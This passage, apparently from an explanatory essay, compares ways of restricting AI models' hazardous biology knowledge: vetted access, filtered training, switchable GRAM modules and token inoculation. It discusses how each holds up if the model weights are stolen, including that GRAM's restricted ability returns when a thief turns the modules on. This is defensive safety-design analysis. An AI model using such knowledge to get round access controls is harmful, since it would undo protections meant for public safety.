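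A government could decide who gets access, starting with the American system for vetting scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. Researchers abroad would need another way to get access. If an American company or agency refused them, their governments might share fewer virus samples, as the WHO's experts feared in 2012. Government approval would also raise the problem of secret pressure on companies, since an agency could withhold access from its critics as well as from dangerous people.

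The company hosting a model can first approve a few institutions for one subject, examine how they use the model, and withdraw access if something goes wrong. The officials handling the H5N1 papers could not have taken back a method once they had sent it to a laboratory. The company cannot take back individual answers either, because an approved user can save them and pass them on.

### If someone steals the full model

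Restricting access leaves the hazardous knowledge in a file that someone could steal. If a developer only ever trains a filtered model, the stolen copy lacks that knowledge too. With GRAM, a thief who takes the whole model only has to turn the modules on. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's setting from zero to one restored the missing ability to the level of an ordinary model, with no retraining.

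The designs are not equally exposed to theft. A company with two models could run the full model on a few closely guarded machines, so that a thief who broke into the public service would find only the filtered one. It could protect GRAM in a similar way by storing the restricted modules away from the public servers. Like a compartment, this would limit what one break-in could reveal, but the company would lose some of the convenience of switching modules on and off in a single model.

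Token inoculation does not allow this separation, because every copy of the model contains the hazardous knowledge, including the copies that serve the public. The same is true of a full model behind a credential check. In both cases, one stolen copy would defeat the restriction, and closing the thief's account would make no difference.
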